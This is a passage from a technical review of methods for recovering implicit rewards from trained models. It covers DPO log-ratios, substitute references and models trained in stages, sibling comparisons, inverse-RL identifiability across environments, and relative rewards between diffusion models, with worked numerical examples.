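Later work has mostly treated the endogenous reward as a useful signal with a known bias. In *LC-ERD*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) object that it measures how likely a step of reasoning is, not whether the step is sound. Their method samples several solutions, keeps those that pass a check on how they end, and combines the model's logits on these solutions into a consensus. It then adds a potential-shaping term that depends on the current policy's distance from the consensus. They report reasoning accuracy 8.5% to 14.2% higher than with standard endogenous rewards.

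The shaping term may not be responsible for the gain. A fixed potential leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so it couldn't stop that policy from favouring likely but unsound steps. The potential in *LC-ERD* changes with the policy, so this guarantee doesn't strictly apply. But the training loss also contains a separate term that pulls the model's logits towards the consensus, which could account for much of the gain. The check on solutions also adds information that the original logits lack. The result is therefore better evidence that the endogenous reward needs to be supplemented from outside than that it contains a reward for sound reasoning.

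*Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) concerns open-ended writing, where collapse onto the most likely text is more harmful than in mathematics. It considers using the log-probabilities of a specialist model, fine-tuned on good examples of the desired kind of writing, as the reward. Maximising this reward concentrates the model being trained on tokens to which the specialist already assigns high probability, a problem the paper calls triviality bias. To correct this, the paper adds a second, generalist model, so that the reward no longer depends only on the specialist's probabilities.

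Li, Vu and colleagues also add a second model, because maximising total log-probability favours short responses. They fine-tune a pretrained model on 100,000 demonstrations, save a copy halfway through, and reward each token by log(π/π_half), where π is the finished model and π_half is the copy. Reinforcement learning on this reward outperformed fine-tuning alone across four instruction-following benchmarks, for four pretrained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

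They illustrate the token rewards with a calculation of overtime pay. When they changed a correct multiplier of 1.2 to 2.2, the reward fell sharply at the wrong digit and changed little at most other tokens. Like the altered Reddit summaries, this is one hand-made case. Subtracting the halfway model also means that the reward reflects only what the second half of training added. If the model had fully learned to favour a good response by the halfway point, log(π/π_half) is zero for that response.

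## Comparing a model with something other than its training reference

Models other than a half-trained copy can also stand in for the training reference. *Reward Auditor* (2025), which tests reward models, sets π_ref to 1 when a DPO-trained model's reference is unavailable. This in effect assumes a uniform reference over responses. Any substitute gives a number for every response, and the formula for the optimum shows how much that number differs from the reward.

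### The error from a substitute reference

Let q be the substitute. The log-ratio splits into two parts, log(π/q) = log(π/π_ref) + log(π_ref/q). If π is the optimal policy for r, multiplying by β and inserting the inverted formula gives

**β log(π(y|x)/q(y|x)) = r(x,y) + β log(π_ref(y|x)/q(y|x)) − β log Z(x).**

The last term is the usual prompt constant. The middle term is the error, and it varies between responses, so it doesn't cancel when one compares them. In the running example with β = 1, suppose an outsider uses a q with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

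| Response | True reward | π_ref | q | Error, log(π_ref/q) | Reading, log(π/q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.470 | 0.014 |
| B | 1 | 0.15 | 0.30 | −0.693 | −0.149 |
| C | 2 | 0.05 | 0.20 | −1.386 | 0.158 |

B now falls below A, and C's lead over A shrinks from 2 to 0.14. This happens even though q ranks the three responses in the same order as the true reference and differs only in spreading probability more evenly.

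Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of this formula for sequences of decisions. Replacing the reference π₀ with any other positive policy π₁ and adding β log(π₀/π₁) to each step's reward leaves the optimal policy and the soft value function unchanged. They use the lemma to move a solved problem to a new reference, but it applies equally to inferring rewards. Any policy is optimal for its own log-ratio reward, whatever the reference, so an outsider can't detect a wrong reference by checking whether the inferred reward explains the policy.

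Testing more models may not expose the error either. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) points out that the reference enters the DPO loss for a pair of responses only as a fixed offset. If ten models had the same reference and β, the outsider would make the same error on a given pair for all ten, so agreement between the readings would not be evidence that they were right.

The error is smaller when β is smaller. With β = 0.1 and a policy that is optimal for that β, the same q would give gaps of 0.88 and 0.93 instead of the true gaps of 1. But the error can still be large for long responses. If q matches the reference on one response but assigns a 300-token response an average log-probability per token 0.1 higher than the reference does, the error in the reward gap is 3 even with β = 0.1.

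The β that works best may also depend on the reference. When Liu and colleagues used the starting model as the reference, their Mistral model did best with β = 0.01. When they used a stronger Mistral model, the best β was 1. If someone wrongly assumed that the starting model was the reference in the second case, the error in their implicit reward would be the log-ratio between the two references multiplied by 1, not 0.01. In another run, the trained model and its reference had different tokenizers, so one can still compare the probabilities of whole responses, but there are no matching tokens from which to compute token log-ratios.

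### Models trained in stages

The most likely wrong reference is a model from the wrong stage of training. A typical language model goes through pretraining on general text, fine-tuning on demonstrations, and then reinforcement learning with the fine-tuned model as the reference. Call the models after these stages p₀, p₁ and p₂. Someone who compares the final model with the pretrained one gets

β log(p₂/p₀) = r + β log(p₁/p₀) − β log Z(x),

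so everything that fine-tuning changed counts as reward. Suppose the reference in the running example came from a pretrained model that preferred B:

| Response | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | After RL | Reading against fine-tuned | Reading against pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.507 | −0.456 | 0.525 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.259 | 0.544 | −0.842 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.234 | 1.544 | 0.851 |

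In a comparison with the pretrained model, B looks like the worst response by a wide margin. Reinforcement learning raised B's odds relative to A, but fine-tuning had already cut B's probability to a quarter.

If the question is what post-training as a whole changed, comparing with the pretrained model seems reasonable, and one could argue that it is the better choice because demonstrations also reflect what the developers want. But the weight given to each stage depends on β. Dividing the reading by β gives r/β + log(p₁/p₀), up to a constant, so making the penalty ten times weaker makes the reward count ten times as much relative to the demonstrations, even though nobody changed their view of either. The sum describes the change in the model, but it would be a stretch to call it the developers' overall goal.

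The same problem arises with several stages of reinforcement learning. Suppose the developers first train on a preference reward r_a with weight β_a, then on a correctness reward r_b with weight β_b, each time using the model from the previous stage as the reference. If both stages reach their optimum, the log-ratio between the final model and the original fine-tuned model is r_a/β_a + r_b/β_b, up to a prompt constant. With β_a = 0.1 and β_b = 0.01, one unit of correctness reward adds as much to the log-ratio as ten units of preference reward.

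Now suppose the correctness stage kept the fine-tuned model as its reference. The optimum depends on the reference and not on where training started, so the preference reward has no effect on the final model at the optimum. An outsider who compared the final model with its immediate predecessor would recover r_b/β_b − r_a/β_a and conclude that the last stage punished whatever the preference stage had rewarded. In a sense it did, but only because the penalty pulled the model back towards the fine-tuned one, not because of the reward in that stage.

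The stage before DPO can affect the sign of the log-ratios, log(π/q). Their average over responses sampled from q is −KL(q ‖ π), which is never positive. Rafailov and colleagues therefore expected log-ratios to fall during DPO if the model had first been fine-tuned on similar responses, which happened in the summarisation experiment. Without that fine-tuning, the log-ratios of the preferred summaries stayed above zero.

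### Siblings with different rewards

A substitute reference can also be useful, if it is a sibling of the trained model, meaning another model trained against the same reference. Suppose two siblings π₁ and π₂ are optimal for rewards r₁ and r₂ with the same β. Both contain the factor π_ref, which cancels in their ratio:

**β log(π₂/π₁) = r₂ − r₁ + a prompt constant.**

This works without knowing the reference. As a check, suppose a sibling of the model in the running example had rewards of 0, 2 and 1 for A, B and C. Its probabilities would be 0.391, 0.542 and 0.066, and its log-ratios to the original model would be −0.259, 0.741 and −1.259. Subtracting A's log-ratio from the other two gives 1 for B and −1 for C, which are the true differences between the two sets of rewards.

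Theorem 1 of Adamczyk and colleagues is closely related to this derivation. They consider an old task and a new one that differ only in their rewards, and show that the optimal policy for the new task is also optimal for the difference between the rewards, with the old task's policy as the reference. They wanted to reuse old solutions, so that an agent that has learned to reach one goal in a maze can learn to reach another faster. The theorem can also be used in reverse to work out what the ratio of two siblings measures, and it holds for sequences of decisions with random results. For single steps, the reward difference is still identifiable only up to potential shaping.

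Comparing siblings, which are models trained from the same reference, could separate rewards that comparing a model with its reference can't. If developers train one model for helpfulness and another for helpfulness plus harmlessness, the log-ratio between the two gives the harmlessness reward alone, up to a constant. But any reward the two models share cancels out. If both were rewarded equally for flattery, their ratio would contain no trace of it. This seriously limits the method's use for finding flaws, because siblings from one developer probably share many of them. Comparing a model with the reference reveals the whole reward because the reference is equivalent to a sibling whose reward is zero.

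The cancellation fails if the siblings had different references. If two releases each began with a new round of fine-tuning, their log-ratio includes the log-ratio between the two fine-tuned models, which is the same kind of error as before.

### Siblings with different penalties

Siblings with the same reward are informative if they had different penalties. This too follows directly from the formula for the optimum. Let π_a and π_b be optimal for the same r and the same reference, with weights β_a and β_b. Then

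**log(π_a/π_b) = (1/β_a − 1/β_b) r + a prompt constant.**

For the running example with β = 1 and β = 2:

| Response | Probability, β = 1 | Probability, β = 2 | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.507 | 0.676 | −0.287 |
| B | 0.259 | 0.209 | 0.213 |
| C | 0.234 | 0.115 | 0.713 |

The gaps are 0.5 and 0.5. Since 1/1 − 1/2 = 0.5, dividing by 0.5 recovers the true gaps of 1.

If both weights are known, the two models also determine the reference. Up to a constant, log π_ref equals (β_a log π_a − β_b log π_b)/(β_a − β_b). In this example, squaring the probabilities for β = 2, dividing by those for β = 1 and rescaling gives reference probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The two models together contain as much information as a model and its reference, but neither does alone.

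If the weights are unknown, the scale of the reward is unknown too. Someone who also doesn't know which model had the smaller β can't tell r from −r, because swapping the two weights reverses every reward gap and gives a different but valid reference distribution that explains both models perfectly.

A third sibling would make it possible to test the premises. With weights of 0.5, 1 and 2, the log-probability gaps between responses should change twice as much from 1 to 0.5 as from 2 to 1. If they don't, at least one premise is false, most likely the assumption that training reached the optimum.

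The weights should also be far apart. Recovering the reward means multiplying the log-ratio by β_aβ_b/(β_b − β_a). With weights of 0.10 and 0.09, this factor is 0.9 in magnitude, compared with 0.1 for a single model and its reference, so the same error in the log-ratio produces an error nine times as large in the reward.

Liu and colleagues trained siblings of this kind, with five values of β from 0.1 to 0.005, and released the checkpoints, so others could try the test. There are reasons to expect the test to fail. Fisch and colleagues showed that DPO on a finite dataset needn't reach the optimum for its β. Liu and colleagues also found that the change from the reference was concentrated on a small set of tokens. Among frequent tokens, training lowered the probability of the end-of-text token most, and more strongly for smaller β. The ratio of two of these siblings would therefore assign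 a low reward to stopping. This could reflect a real preference for long answers in GPT-4, which scored the training data, or it could come from instability allowed by weak regularisation. Two siblings aren't enough to tell the difference.

### The same reward in two environments

None of these comparisons removes potential shaping, so inferring per-step rewards still leaves one unknown value per state. Cao and colleagues show that observing a second agent can remove this ambiguity if it has the same reward but either a different discount factor or an environment that responds differently to its actions.

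Let the two problems have discount factors γ and γ̃ and transition probabilities T and T̃, with the same states and actions. The pair is *value-distinguishing* if the equation

w(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′|s,a) w̃(s′), for every state s and action a,

holds only when at least one of the functions w and w̃ is constant. Each side is a shaping term for one of the environments. A change to the reward stays hidden from someone who watches both agents only if it is a shaping term in both, and the definition requires that no such change exist apart from adding a constant. Theorem 2 states that if the pair is value-distinguishing and some reward is consistent with both policies, that reward is identified up to a constant.

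The proof turns inference into linear algebra. Each policy gives an expression for the reward in terms of its own unknown value function, v or ṽ. The reward is the same, so the two expressions are equal:

**β log(π(a|s)/π̃(a|s)) = γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′) − v(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′|s,a) ṽ(s′) + ṽ(s).**

With n states and k actions, this is a system of nk equations in 2n unknowns. The difference between any two solutions satisfies the equation in the definition, so v is known up to a constant. Together, v and π give the reward.

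Cao and colleagues do not include a reference model. If both agents had the same reference, it would cancel on the left-hand side, and one could solve for v and ṽ without knowing it. However, the recovered reward would be r + β log π_ref. A second environment therefore removes the ambiguity from shaping but not the ambiguity from an unknown reference.

The running example shows how changing the discount factor helps identify rewards. The second tokens of B and C receive the developers' rewards of 1 and 2, and the first token they share receives none. At the prompt, the model chooses between A and the shared token, whose total value is its own reward plus γ times the value of what follows. The log-odds of the shared token against A are −0.029 with γ = 1 and −0.708 with γ = 0.5. Dividing the difference, 0.679, by the change in γ gives 1.357, the value after the shared token. This leaves nothing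 to attribute to the token's own reward. That reward must therefore equal A's, which one policy alone couldn't have established.

Cao and colleagues ran a numerical test on a random problem with 10 states and 5 actions. The rewards they inferred from one policy with γ = 0.95 reproduced that policy almost exactly but were far from the true rewards. After adding a policy with γ = 0.25, they recovered the true rewards up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller. They also proved that two discount factors always suffice when the state changes linearly with the action, the noise is Gaussian and the reward is quadratic.

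Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the definition into a condition that a computer can check. The condition uses a matrix that places I − γT_a and I − γ̃T̃_a side by side, with one block of rows for each action a. With n states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2n − 1, which means that constants are the only solutions of the homogeneous system. For three agents, the required rank is 3n − 1. In 100 random two-agent problems with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always the required 35. The condition also held in a grid of 100 squares where the two agents' moves went astray with different probabilities.

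Random problems may make identification look easier than it is, since their actions have varied effects in every state. An investment model that Rolland and colleagues took from economics had 400 states and a rank of 552, but identification requires 799. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, such as sales, they could identify the weights exactly.

### Environments that differ too little

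Even when the rank condition holds, the estimated rewards can be inaccurate. Cao and colleagues warn that the linear system must also be well conditioned, which they measure by the ratio of its largest singular value to its second smallest. (The smallest is always zero, because of the constants.) If the ratio is large, a small error in the policies becomes a large error in the rewards. In the running example, discount factors of 1 and 0.99 satisfy the requirement in principle. But inferring the value means dividing the change in log-odds by 0.01, so an error of 0.01 in the log-odds would change the inferred value by 1, as much as the gap between B and C.

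Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example where the inferred reward has the wrong sign. An agent earns a reward of 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. Its actions have no effect on the next state in one environment, while in a second environment one action in state 0 slightly changes the probabilities of the next state. The rank condition holds however slight this effect is. But the agent behaves almost at random in both environments because its actions have so little effect, so the opposite reward fits its behavior nearly as well. In a third environment, where the agent can choose whether to leave state 1, the formulas give a 64% probability of leaving under the opposite reward and 34% under the true reward.

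Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour propose replacing the rank with principal angles, which measure how close two subspaces are to overlapping. The shaping terms of each environment form a subspace. If the two subspaces share only the constants but nearly overlap elsewhere, limited data can't separate them. They prove that if the angle is large enough given the accuracy of the estimates, the inferred reward leads to near-optimal behaviour under any transition probabilities.

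Someone who can choose the environments doesn't have to rely on the angle being large. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that first observes the expert in every available environment in turn. Once the reward estimate is good enough to guide the choice, the method picks the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. The worst loss across the environments then falls roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds, regardless of how many environments there are. The method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives tested. The guarantee assumes a reward linear in known features and an expert with a known β. The method can't help with reward directions that no available environment reveals, which is the main difficulty for text.

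### What this offers for text

Language models all generate text by appending tokens, so they have the same dynamics. If two models also share a discount factor, reward, reference and β, they have the same optimal policy, and observing the second adds no information about the reward.

Comparing two models that differ only in their discount factor γ would identify all the token rewards up to one constant per prompt, once the reference is known. For agents that differ only in γ, Rolland and colleagues show that the remaining ambiguity comes from functions of the state whose expected next value is the same for every action. In text, such a function must take the same value after every possible next token. One of those tokens ends the text, so if all finished texts count as one state with a value of zero, the function must be zero at every prefix that the model has written. It can be nonzero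 only at the prompt.

This is more than the assumptions about sparse or state-only rewards could achieve, but an outsider is unlikely to find such a pair of models, since training on text usually doesn't discount rewards. Developers could train such a pair on purpose, but they would have to choose the discount factor γ carefully, because a γ of 0.99 reduces a reward at the end of a 500-token response to 0.7% of its value.

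Adding more environments would never remove the prompt constant. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts is enough to identify the reward up to a single constant if part of the state evolves independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state. Their examples include the wind and shocks to a firm's productivity. A prompt that stays fixed while the model writes also meets this condition. The missing constant needn't prevent predictions, though. In a grid with wind, the researchers never recovered the reward, but after observing four experts under different winds, they could train an optimal agent for any other wind.

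The dynamics do vary when a model uses tools. In the coin-flipping example, suppose the reward is 1 for heads and 0 for tails or for not calling the tool. With β = 1, the log-odds of calling the tool equal the reference's log-odds plus the probability of heads. If one model trains with a fair coin and another model with the same reference trains with a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, their log-odds differ by 0.4. Dividing this by the difference in the probability of heads, also 0.4, gives 1, the reward gap between heads and tails. Comparing transcripts from only one of the models could not reveal this gap.

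With only the fair coin, rewards of −9 for heads and 10 for tails would explain the model's behaviour just as well, because they also average 0.5. With the biased coin, they would average −7.1. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves more generally that if the data depend only on such averages, a reward inferred in one environment can have any value for actions whose results are distributed differently in the new environment.

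But changing the tools doesn't identify the rewards of single tokens. The model appends its own tokens in the same way in every environment, so changing the tools can't reveal potential shaping in the middle of a message. A pair of environments that differ only in their tools is therefore never value-distinguishing, though it can show the value the model assigns to the results of its tool calls.

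Theorem 2 also requires each policy to be optimal in its own environment. A trained model's weights don't change when it is given a new tool, so if nothing in its input shows that the coin is biased, it will call the tool exactly as often as it did when the coin was fair. If the prompt described the coin, a model trained on many such descriptions might respond nearly optimally to each. But the two prompts would then be different states, and the reference might also call the tool more often when the prompt describes a coin that favours heads. The reference would then no longer cancel, so the outsider would need it.

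## The relative reward of two diffusion models

We can't calculate log-ratios as directly for diffusion models as for language models, because the probability of a finished image is hard to compute. But a diffusion model's network gives the direction in which a small change would make an image more probable, and comparing these directions in two models lets us recover the log-ratio up to a constant.

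### Following and steering a score

Adding random noise of strength t to a set of images gives noisy images with probability density p_t. The score is the gradient of log p_t(x), which points in the direction that raises the log-density of a noisy image x fastest. A diffusion model is a network s(x,t) that approximates the score. At each denoising step, the sampler moves the image by a drift and adds fresh noise of size g(t). The drift is g(t)² times s(x,t), plus a term that doesn't depend on the network. The same process can produce plans for an agent by denoising a whole trajectory of states and actions instead of an image.

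Classifier guidance steers this process without retraining the model. Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that a noisy image x shows a cat. By Bayes' rule, the score of cat images is the original score plus the gradient of log p(cat|x), so adding the classifier's gradient at each step makes the sampler draw cats. In practice, developers multiply this gradient by a guidance scale ω. The sampler can follow the gradient of any other function ρ(x,t), such as a reward, in the same way.

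*Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2023) defines the relative reward of two diffusion models as the function that would turn a "base" model into an "expert" model.

### Why the steering term is unique

Their Theorem 4.1 compares two processes with drifts f⁽¹⁾ and f⁽²⁾ that start at the same random point and receive the same random noise. The drifts must be Lipschitz, meaning that they change at a limited rate, and g must be bounded, continuous and positive at the start. Exactly one Lipschitz steering term h, added to the first drift, makes the first process coincide with the second at every moment with probability 1:

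**h(x,t) = f⁽²⁾(x,t) − f⁽¹⁾(x,t).**

This h works because it makes the two equations identical, and such equations have only one solution. To show that h is unique, Nuti and colleagues suppose that another term h̃ also works. Subtracting one process from the other cancels the noise and leaves the integral of h̃ − h along the path, which must be zero at every moment. Differentiating shows that h̃ equals h at every point on the path. The noise gives the path some chance of passing near any given point, so by continuity the two terms are equal everywhere.

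The fixed parts of the drifts cancel too, leaving g(t)² times the difference between the scores. Steering the base therefore means adding s⁽²⁾ − s⁽¹⁾ to its score. If both scores are exact, this difference is the gradient of log p_t⁽²⁾ − log p_t⁽¹⁾, so

**ρ(x,t) = log[ p_t⁽²⁾(x) / p_t⁽¹⁾(x) ] + c(t).**

At zero noise, this is the log-ratio with β = 1 and the base model as the reference. The gradient doesn't determine c(t), so each noise level has one unknown constant.

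Suppose each "image" is a single number, the base is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the reward is r(x) = x, and β = 1. Tilting the base by exp(x) gives an expert with mean 1 and variance 1. After adding noise with variance σ², the base's score is −x/(1 + σ²) and the expert's is −(x − 1)/(1 + σ²). The expert's score minus the base's is 1/(1 + σ²), which is the slope of the relative reward. This slope is 1 without noise, the same as the true reward's, but falls to 0.1 when the noise variance is 9.

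The slope shrinks because the relative reward of a noisy image is a soft value. It equals, up to a constant, the logarithm of the average of exp(r) over the images that the base model might produce from x. The partial sums of token log-ratios in text are similar. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) defines the corresponding value for a KL penalty on every denoising step. That value is expressed as a cost, and it equals the negative of the reward only at the last step. Someone who wants the reward should therefore evaluate ρ close to zero noise.

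The uniqueness of the relative reward depends on matching the expert's whole denoising process. Suppose a base process starts at 0 and only adds noise for one unit of time, ending with mean 0 and variance 1. A constant push of 1 moves the final mean to 1, as does a push that grows steadily from 0 to 2 or one that falls steadily from 2 to 0. All three give the same distribution of final samples, and each is the gradient of a linear function of x, but at the end the slopes of these functions are 1, 2 and 0. Only the first matches the slope of the true reward r(x) = x.

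When developers fine-tune a diffusion model with a reward on finished images, and no penalty keeps each denoising step close to the base model, the fine-tuning can concentrate its changes early or late in the denoising. The relative reward of the two models would still be unique, but at zero noise it need not equal the log-ratio of the probability densities they assign to a finished image.

### Scores that are not gradients

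A trained network only approximates the score, so its output may not be the gradient of any function. In two dimensions, for example, the field (−y, x) points anticlockwise around the origin. A function with this gradient would have to increase all the way around a circle and still return to its starting value, which is impossible. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) describes the result as cyclic preferences, in which a₁ is better than a₂, a₂ than a₃, and a₃ than a₁.

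Nuti and colleagues get around this by choosing the gradient field closest to the score difference. Their Proposition 4.3 shows that, at each noise level, a unique field minimises the squared distance

∫ ‖f(x) − (s⁽²⁾(x,t) − s⁽¹⁾(x,t))‖² dx

among gradient fields and their limits. An actual function can come as close to this minimum as one likes, so they define a relative reward to within an error ε.

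The proposition assumes that the squared score difference has a finite integral over the whole space. This excludes even the example with two normal distributions, where the difference is constant and the integral over the line is infinite. The training algorithm avoids this problem by averaging over noisy data, but it computes a different projection. If the score difference is a gradient, the two projections agree wherever there is data. Otherwise, the learned reward can depend on the dataset. Suppose the difference is the circular field (−y, x) and the noisy data form a round cloud centred at (m, 0). The best-fitting gradient is then (0, m), which corresponds to a reward of m·y. From the same two models, the network would therefore learn a reward that increases with y if m = 3 but decreases with y if m = −3.

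The algorithm itself is simple. It takes a trajectory or image from the data, adds noise of a random strength, runs both diffusion models on the result, and adjusts a third network ρ_θ to reduce

‖∇ρ_θ(x_t,t) − (s⁽²⁾(x_t,t) − s⁽¹⁾(x_t,t))‖².

The method doesn't need a simulator or further reinforcement learning. A second version doesn't need the training data either, because it generates samples with the two models and records both models' outputs at each step.

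In their experiments, Nuti and colleagues actually fitted the difference between the models' predicted means for the next, less noisy sample, because this worked slightly better. They treat this as a change of scale that ω can absorb, but a single ω cannot do so because the factor relating means to scores varies with the noise level. The extracted reward's ordering at a given noise level is unchanged, but its scale is arbitrary.

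### When the relative reward is the true reward

Nuti and colleagues use Levine's framework, in which an optimal agent's trajectories τ have probability proportional to p(τ) exp(Σ r), where p(τ) is a prior. (Their formula has exp(−Σ r), which would make r a cost.) If the base model is this prior, the relative reward at zero noise is the trajectory's total reward plus a constant. With any other base, it also includes the log-ratio of the prior to the base, which is the usual error from using a substitute reference.

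To get a reward for each step, Nuti and colleagues also assume that ρ is the average, over the trajectory, of a single function of state and action. If both agents have the same distribution of starting states and choose actions based only on the current state, the environment's transition probabilities cancel in the ratio, and a trajectory's log-ratio is the sum of log(π₂/π₁) over its steps. The step log-ratio therefore fits the assumed form exactly, apart from a factor for the trajectory's length. As with tokens, this log-ratio is an advantage that includes future value, so even a perfect fit may not recover the expert's reward at each step.

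### The experiments of 2023

The first tests used Maze2D, where an agent pushes a ball through a maze. For each of four mazes, Nuti and colleagues trained a base model on trajectories between random points and eight expert models, each on trajectories to its own fixed goal. They extracted a relative reward for each of the 32 experts with five random seeds, smoothed it slightly, and counted a success if its highest point was within one grid cell of the true goal. They succeeded in 78.12% of the 160 cases, with a margin of 6.40 points. The margin assumes the cases are independent, but each goal accounts for five of them. A random guess would also succeed fairly often in a small maze. In a smaller test of 24 configurations, with 10,000 recorded steps instead of 10 million, the success rate was still 75.0%.

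New agents trained from scratch on the extracted rewards earned on average 73.72% of what agents trained on the true reward earned, ranging from about 65% in the medium maze to 82% in the open one. Training new agents is a stronger test than finding the peak, because a reward with its peak in the right place can still lead an agent into a dead end.

The mazes also suit the method unusually well. The base data contain journeys to every part of the maze, while the expert data contain only journeys to one goal. If nothing else differs, then by Bayes' rule the ratio p⁽²⁾(τ)/p⁽¹⁾(τ) is proportional to the probability that a journey has that goal, given its path. The relative reward then measures how clearly the path indicates that goal, so it should peak at the goal.

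In the locomotion tests, simulated robots have to run forward as fast as possible. The base models learned from low-scoring data and the experts from high-scoring data, so the base was not a reward-agnostic prior. Nuti and colleagues used the relative reward to steer the base, and compared it with a discriminator, a network trained to tell base trajectories from expert ones:

| Robot | Unsteered | Steered by discriminator | Steered by relative reward |
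|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 30.38 | 30.41 | 31.65 |
| Hopper | 24.67 | 25.12 | 27.04 |
| Walker2D | 28.20 | 27.98 | 38.40 |
| Mean | 27.75 | 27.84 | 32.36 |

All three improvements are statistically significant, but Walker2D accounts for about three quarters of the total gain. On the usual scale for these tasks, an expert scores about 100. An exact relative reward would turn the base model into the expert, so either the extracted reward or the steering is evidently far from exact. Hopper's score ranged from 19.65 to 25.03 across guidance scales and stopping points, so some settings did worse than no steering.

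The same rewards also improved a better model that was not used to train them, raising its mean from 71.44 to 78.78. The discriminator raised it to 75.65, though it did slightly better than the relative reward on HalfCheetah. In theory, a perfect discriminator trained on equal numbers of base and expert samples has log-odds equal to the log-ratio, which is the relative reward. The difference in results therefore reflects how well each method estimates the same function.

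The last experiment compared Stable Diffusion with Safe Stable Diffusion, using 4,703 prompts that other researchers had designed to produce unsafe images. The extracted reward separated the two models' outputs with over 90% accuracy. In the examples Nuti and colleagues inspected, images with high rewards were harmless and those with low rewards were often violent or hateful.

Safe Stable Diffusion has the same weights as Stable Diffusion and differs only in its sampler, which steers away from a list of undesirable concepts during denoising. No one trained this "expert" on a reward, so the experiment shows that a relative reward can describe a difference between two generators whatever its cause. A network could also tell the two models apart by a harmless difference in style, so high accuracy alone doesn't establish that the reward detects harmful content. The inspected images suggest that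 content matters too, but there were only a few of them.

### Implicit rewards in preference-trained image generators

Later work has mostly started from a model and its training reference. Diffusion-DPO adapts DPO to images, and its implicit reward is in principle the log-ratio reward of the finished image. To make this computable, the method uses the probability of the whole denoising path instead, as *Linear-DPO* (2026) explains. This is still too expensive to average over, so a further approximation replaces the model's own denoising paths with paths made by adding noise to the image. Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, write the resulting reward at one noise level as

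**r_t(x₀) = ‖ε − ε_ref(x_t,t)‖² − ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t,t)‖²,**

where x_t is the image x₀ with noise ε added, and ε_θ and ε_ref are the trained model's and the reference's guesses at that noise. An image has a positive implicit reward if the trained model denoises it better than the reference does. Computing it requires only noisy copies of the image and no new samples, a convenience that *GDRO* (2026) uses to fit implicit rewards to the scores of whole groups of images.

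The quantity r_t is a rough substitute for the log-ratio. In the example with normal distributions, the log-ratio is x₀ − 0.5. Averaged over the added noise, r_t is 0.5 times the log-ratio when the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and 0.02 times when it is 10. With a standard deviation of 1, the noise drawn also shifts r_t by about 0.5 in either direction, as much as a one-unit change in reward does. A suitably weighted sum over all noise levels would recover the log-ratio exactly if each model perfectly reversed the noising of its own images. Preference training doesn't enforce this, so an outsider who computes the sum for a real model may not get the log-ratio.

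Kang and colleagues found a similar imbalance in a real image generator. They measured the average implicit reward on 500 pairs of images for each of ten ranges of noise, and it was much smaller in some ranges than in others. It was small in the early denoising steps, which settle the overall content of an image. To correct this, they give these steps more weight during training. This is sensible for learning preferences, but it means that an outsider needs to know the weights to recover the reward.

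They also update the reference during training and freeze it once it has moved a set distance from the original model. Together, the changes raised Diffusion-DPO's average win rate against Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 69.4% to 78.8%, as judged by five automatic scores. *TDM-R1* (2026), which trains generators that need only a few steps, also uses a changing reference, because a frozen one may hinder reward learning. As with language models, when the reference changes during training, comparing the final model with the original doesn't recover the reward that the training fitted.

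Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2025) come closest to the relative reward in *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance*. They define the implicit reward of a noisy image as β log(p_θ,t/p_ref,t), whose gradient is β times the score difference. This is β times the function of Nuti and colleagues, with the true reference as the base. Their sampler uses the score s_ref + w(s_θ − s_ref), and they argue that w has the same effect as retraining with β/w in place of β. *DeRaDiff* (2026) also blends a reference model with its fine-tuned version to explore different values of β with little compute.

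The equivalence assumes that fine-tuning reached the optimum, and even then it is only approximate at high noise. Suppose β = 1 and a noisy image is equally likely to become an image with reward 0 or one with reward 2. Its soft value is 1.43, and w = 2 doubles this to 2.87. Retraining with β = 0.5 would give log[(1 + e⁴)/2], or 3.33, before rescaling by β. In a one-dimensional test with a weak linear reward, Jin and colleagues' samples closely matched the predicted distributions. They also report that w above 1 improves fine-tuned image generators on many tasks, including legible text and human preference scores. This is evidence that the score difference points towards higher training reward, but it doesn't test the sizes of the reward gaps.

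*Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* (2026) trains a reward predictor on top of a frozen image diffusion model. It adds 32 tokens to the model and trains a side branch to predict human choices from very noisy images. The predictor outperforms similar ones on three of four benchmarks. It learns its scores from human choices, so they provide little information about any reward implicit in the frozen model.

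### Rewards from a single diffusion policy

Two papers from 2026 extract rewards from a single diffusion model that imitates an expert's actions. Both assume an optimal expert and a known reference, such as a uniform distribution. The score of the action then equals the gradient of the soft Q-function divided by the regularisation weight. Integrating this gradient over actions recovers Q up to an unknown offset for each state.

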